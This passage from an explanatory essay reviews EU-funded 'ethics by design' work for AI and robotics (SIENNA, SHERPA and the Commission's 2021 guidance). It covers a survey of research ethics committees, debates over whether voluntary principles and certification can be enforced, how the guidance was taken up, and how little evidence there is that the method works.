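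The partners found very little guidance on writing these protocols for research in AI and robotics. In August 2018 Tambornino and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 30 members of a European network of research ethics committees, which review proposed studies, and 13 replied. They report that 86% of the committees offered no special guidance on AI and robotics, a figure that doesn't fit 13 replies but would fit 12 out of 14. All the committees in the network specialised in medicine and bioethics, so the result is weak evidence about committees that mostly review computer science. Still, it gave SIENNA a reason to work on guidance for research instead of another general code.

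### Do such guidelines have any force?

A company can endorse a voluntary guideline without changing anything. One committee member made a similar point about genomics in the survey, saying that most abuses happen because people disregard existing rules, so writing more rules won't help much.

Two SIENNA researchers, Anaïs Resseguier and Rowena Rodrigues, called AI ethics "toothless" in a 2020 article. They argued that ethical principles are a poor substitute for law and that companies can easily misuse them. They thought ethics was more useful as a habit of paying close attention to new situations.

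The 2020 framework only partly addresses enforcement. If a board makes a named person responsible for ethics, that person can at least object when a project breaks the company's own rules. Certification adds an outside check, and customers may refuse to buy products without it. But a company can ignore its ethics leader and choose not to seek certification. Only governments can compel it to act differently, and SIENNA left that decision to them.

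The team developed the idea of certification in its revised proposals. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) presents six documents for different audiences. The one for industry recommends certifying staff, and certifying products as ethical both when companies make them and when customers install them. The proposal depends on customer demand to make certification profitable.

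This is in tension with the general strategy in the same report, which says that a product "in and of itself cannot be said to be 'ethical'" and that the strategy is about a method and doesn't give products an ethical label. The two documents could be reconciled if a certificate meant only that the maker had followed the method, but customers would probably take it to mean that the product was safe and fair.

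Another of the six documents addresses the criticism of principles directly. It describes principles as useful but too abstract to deal with deep social and political problems, and recommends paying more attention to context and relationships. This may well be better ethics, but it doesn't give anyone a stronger reason to comply.

### Later use

Ethics by design had its clearest success at the European Commission. In November 2021 the Commission's research department issued *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), a guide for researchers who develop or use AI in EU-funded projects. Dainow and Brey based it on the Expert Group's guidelines and the work of SHERPA and SIENNA, and wrote it for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027.

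They replaced the separate versions for CRISP-DM, Agile and the V-Model with one general process: set the objectives, specify the requirements, design the system in outline, collect and prepare the data, build the system, and test it. Teams match these tasks to their own way of working. The advice is often more concrete than SHERPA's. For example, developers should assume their data are biased until they have shown otherwise, and treat an ethical failure as seriously as a software bug.

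The guidance has six principles, whereas the Expert Group had seven requirements, because technical robustness and safety no longer has its own heading. This is strange in guidance that also covers robots, although Dainow and Brey still tell developers to reduce the risk of physical harm, for instance by giving a voice-controlled system a spoken emergency stop.

Many of the requirements contain the word "MUST" in capitals, but applicants don't have to use the approach, and a disclaimer says the document is not official EU guidance. The document may still have more influence than most voluntary guidelines, because applicants want the Commission's money and it offers them a way to show that they have dealt with ethical concerns. It also warns that failing to meet an important requirement could count against a project's approval.

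The published text seems to have had a hurried final edit. The privacy section still contains what look like two reviewers' comments, one asking whether "we" could add requirements on data trusts.

SHERPA also taught the method. *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 people attended one online course in October 2021, a little over half of those registered, and 31 attended another, a little under half. SIENNA trained Commission staff too, according to its *Sustainability report*. TechEthos' *Adopting Ethics by Design* explains that a later EU-funded project planned to adapt the approach to other technologies.

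Much of this uptake came from a small group of people. Brey was an author of the SHERPA guidelines, the SIENNA framework and the Commission's guidance. SHERPA's coordinator, Bernd Stahl, reviewed both the framework and the guidance. The Commission's decision to issue the guidance suggests that its ethics staff found the approach useful, but it is weak evidence that developers find it useful.

There is even less evidence about whether the method makes AI systems more ethical. Dainow and Brey write that it should prevent ethical problems from surfacing at the testing stage if developers apply it rigorously, but they cite no trial. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that there were few cases of its use. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) calls ethics by design an effective way for organisations to achieve compliance, but a team can complete every compliance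 check and still build a system that treats people badly. A better test than compliance would be to give similar teams the same task, have only half use the method, and ask outsiders to examine the finished systems without knowing which teams had used it.
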